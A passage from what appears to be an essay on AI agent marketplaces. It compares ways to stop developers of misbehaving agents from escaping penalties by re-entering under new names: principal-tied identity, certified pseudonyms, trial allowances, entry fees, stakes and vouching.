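A marketplace can impose the penalty, but it usually can't put a warning into an agent that somebody else runs. The agent's developer would have to add the warning, and has a reason to do so only if lost sales hurt the developer. Neither experiment let sellers return under a new name, which is the easiest way to avoid the penalty. Both experiments suggest that the people who write an agent's instructions are a better target for deterrence than the agent.

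### Ways out and whom they shut out

Each of the following measures makes it harder to profit from a new name, but also gives some entrants an advantage over others.

| Measure | Whom it shuts out | Who gains an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Identity tied to a principal | Developers who can't or won't identify themselves | Developers with a good record from earlier agents |
| One newcomer allowance per principal | Developers with several untested agents | Owners of many legally separate companies |
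| Entry fee | Developers without cash, and those who expect little work | Rich developers |
| Stake | Developers without capital | Developers who can borrow cheaply |
| Vouching | Developers without contacts | Established developers and agents |

If the record is **tied to a principal**, an offender needs a new or borrowed legal identity to start again. The rule m × w > c still applies, with c now the price of that identity. If registering a company costs $200, nobody will do it for $30 worth of trial jobs, but somebody might do it to steal $10,000. The registry must also separate the record from the agent when the agent changes hands, or an offender could buy an agent with a clean record.

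Like family priors, this measure can entrench established developers instead of established agents. Giving the family record a small weight limits the problem here too. A record of theft should keep more weight, since it is stronger evidence about the principal than about any one agent.

Developers can have good reasons to stay anonymous, and Friedman and Resnick propose a way to let them. An issuer gives each person at most one pseudonym per marketplace, without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. The developer hides a new cryptographic key inside an "envelope" and signs the outside with its real identity. The issuer checks that this developer hasn't had a pseudonym before, then signs the envelope in a way that also marks the key inside. The developer then removes the envelope and has a certified pseudonym. In their model, this restores almost full cooperation, because players can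 treat anyone without such a pseudonym as untrustworthy.

The issuer could still guess which developer owns a pseudonym if it appears right after that developer's request, so developers should wait before using theirs. The issuer also needs a monopoly within each marketplace, or developers could collect one pseudonym from each competitor. With only one pseudonym, a banned developer can't return under a new one, but clients still can't sue someone they can't identify, so for large payments the developer would need a stake as well.

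**One allowance per principal.** A principal gets 20 trial jobs no matter how many agents it lists, much as Hierarchical UCB gives each owner one bonus. The allowance doesn't depend on wealth or contacts, so it creates less of a hierarchy than the other measures. But a small developer with ten different specialist agents would have only two trial jobs for each, too few to learn much about them. The marketplace could grant the developer a second allowance once one of its agents has done well.

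An entry fee just above m × w, the total pay for the trial jobs, stops people from joining just to profit from those jobs. If the fee is $31 and the trial jobs pay $30, joining costs an honest developer only $1 overall, but the developer needs the $31 up front. Deterring theft takes a much higher fee, because the offender also gains what it steals.

Friedman and Resnick show why a single entry fee can't suit everyone. In their example, money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. If 10 percent of players leave each round, a fee high enough to keep the rich from cheating would be about 111 units. A poor player expects to gain only about 10 units from the entire game, so the poor would stay out. A lower fee would let them in, but the rich could pay it and still cheat.

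**Stakes.** An honest developer gets a stake back, so it costs less than a fee of the same size. But somebody has to decide when an agent has misbehaved, and whoever decides gains power over newcomers. Friedman and Resnick see the advantage of fees as not needing a judge. A stake that rises with the amount at risk lets poor developers start with small jobs, but they may be stuck with small jobs if they can't raise the money for larger stakes.

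**Vouching.** If an established developer vouches for a newcomer, the newcomer needs neither capital nor a public identity, but it does need to know a developer who trusts it. Established developers may refuse to help a rival or demand a large share of its fees. The registry should limit how many newcomers each developer can vouch for at once, so that a developer can't sell its backing to hundreds of strangers and then abandon its own name.

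A marketplace should let developers choose among these routes, since a developer shut out of one may be able to use another. Each principal that accepts a certified pseudonym could get one allowance of small, reversible jobs that pay little or nothing. For larger amounts, the developer could put down a stake or find a guarantor. Those who can do neither could raise their limits slowly through honest work. An entrant without money, contacts or any acceptable proof of identity could still take unpaid tests, but would depend on individual clients willing to take the risk.
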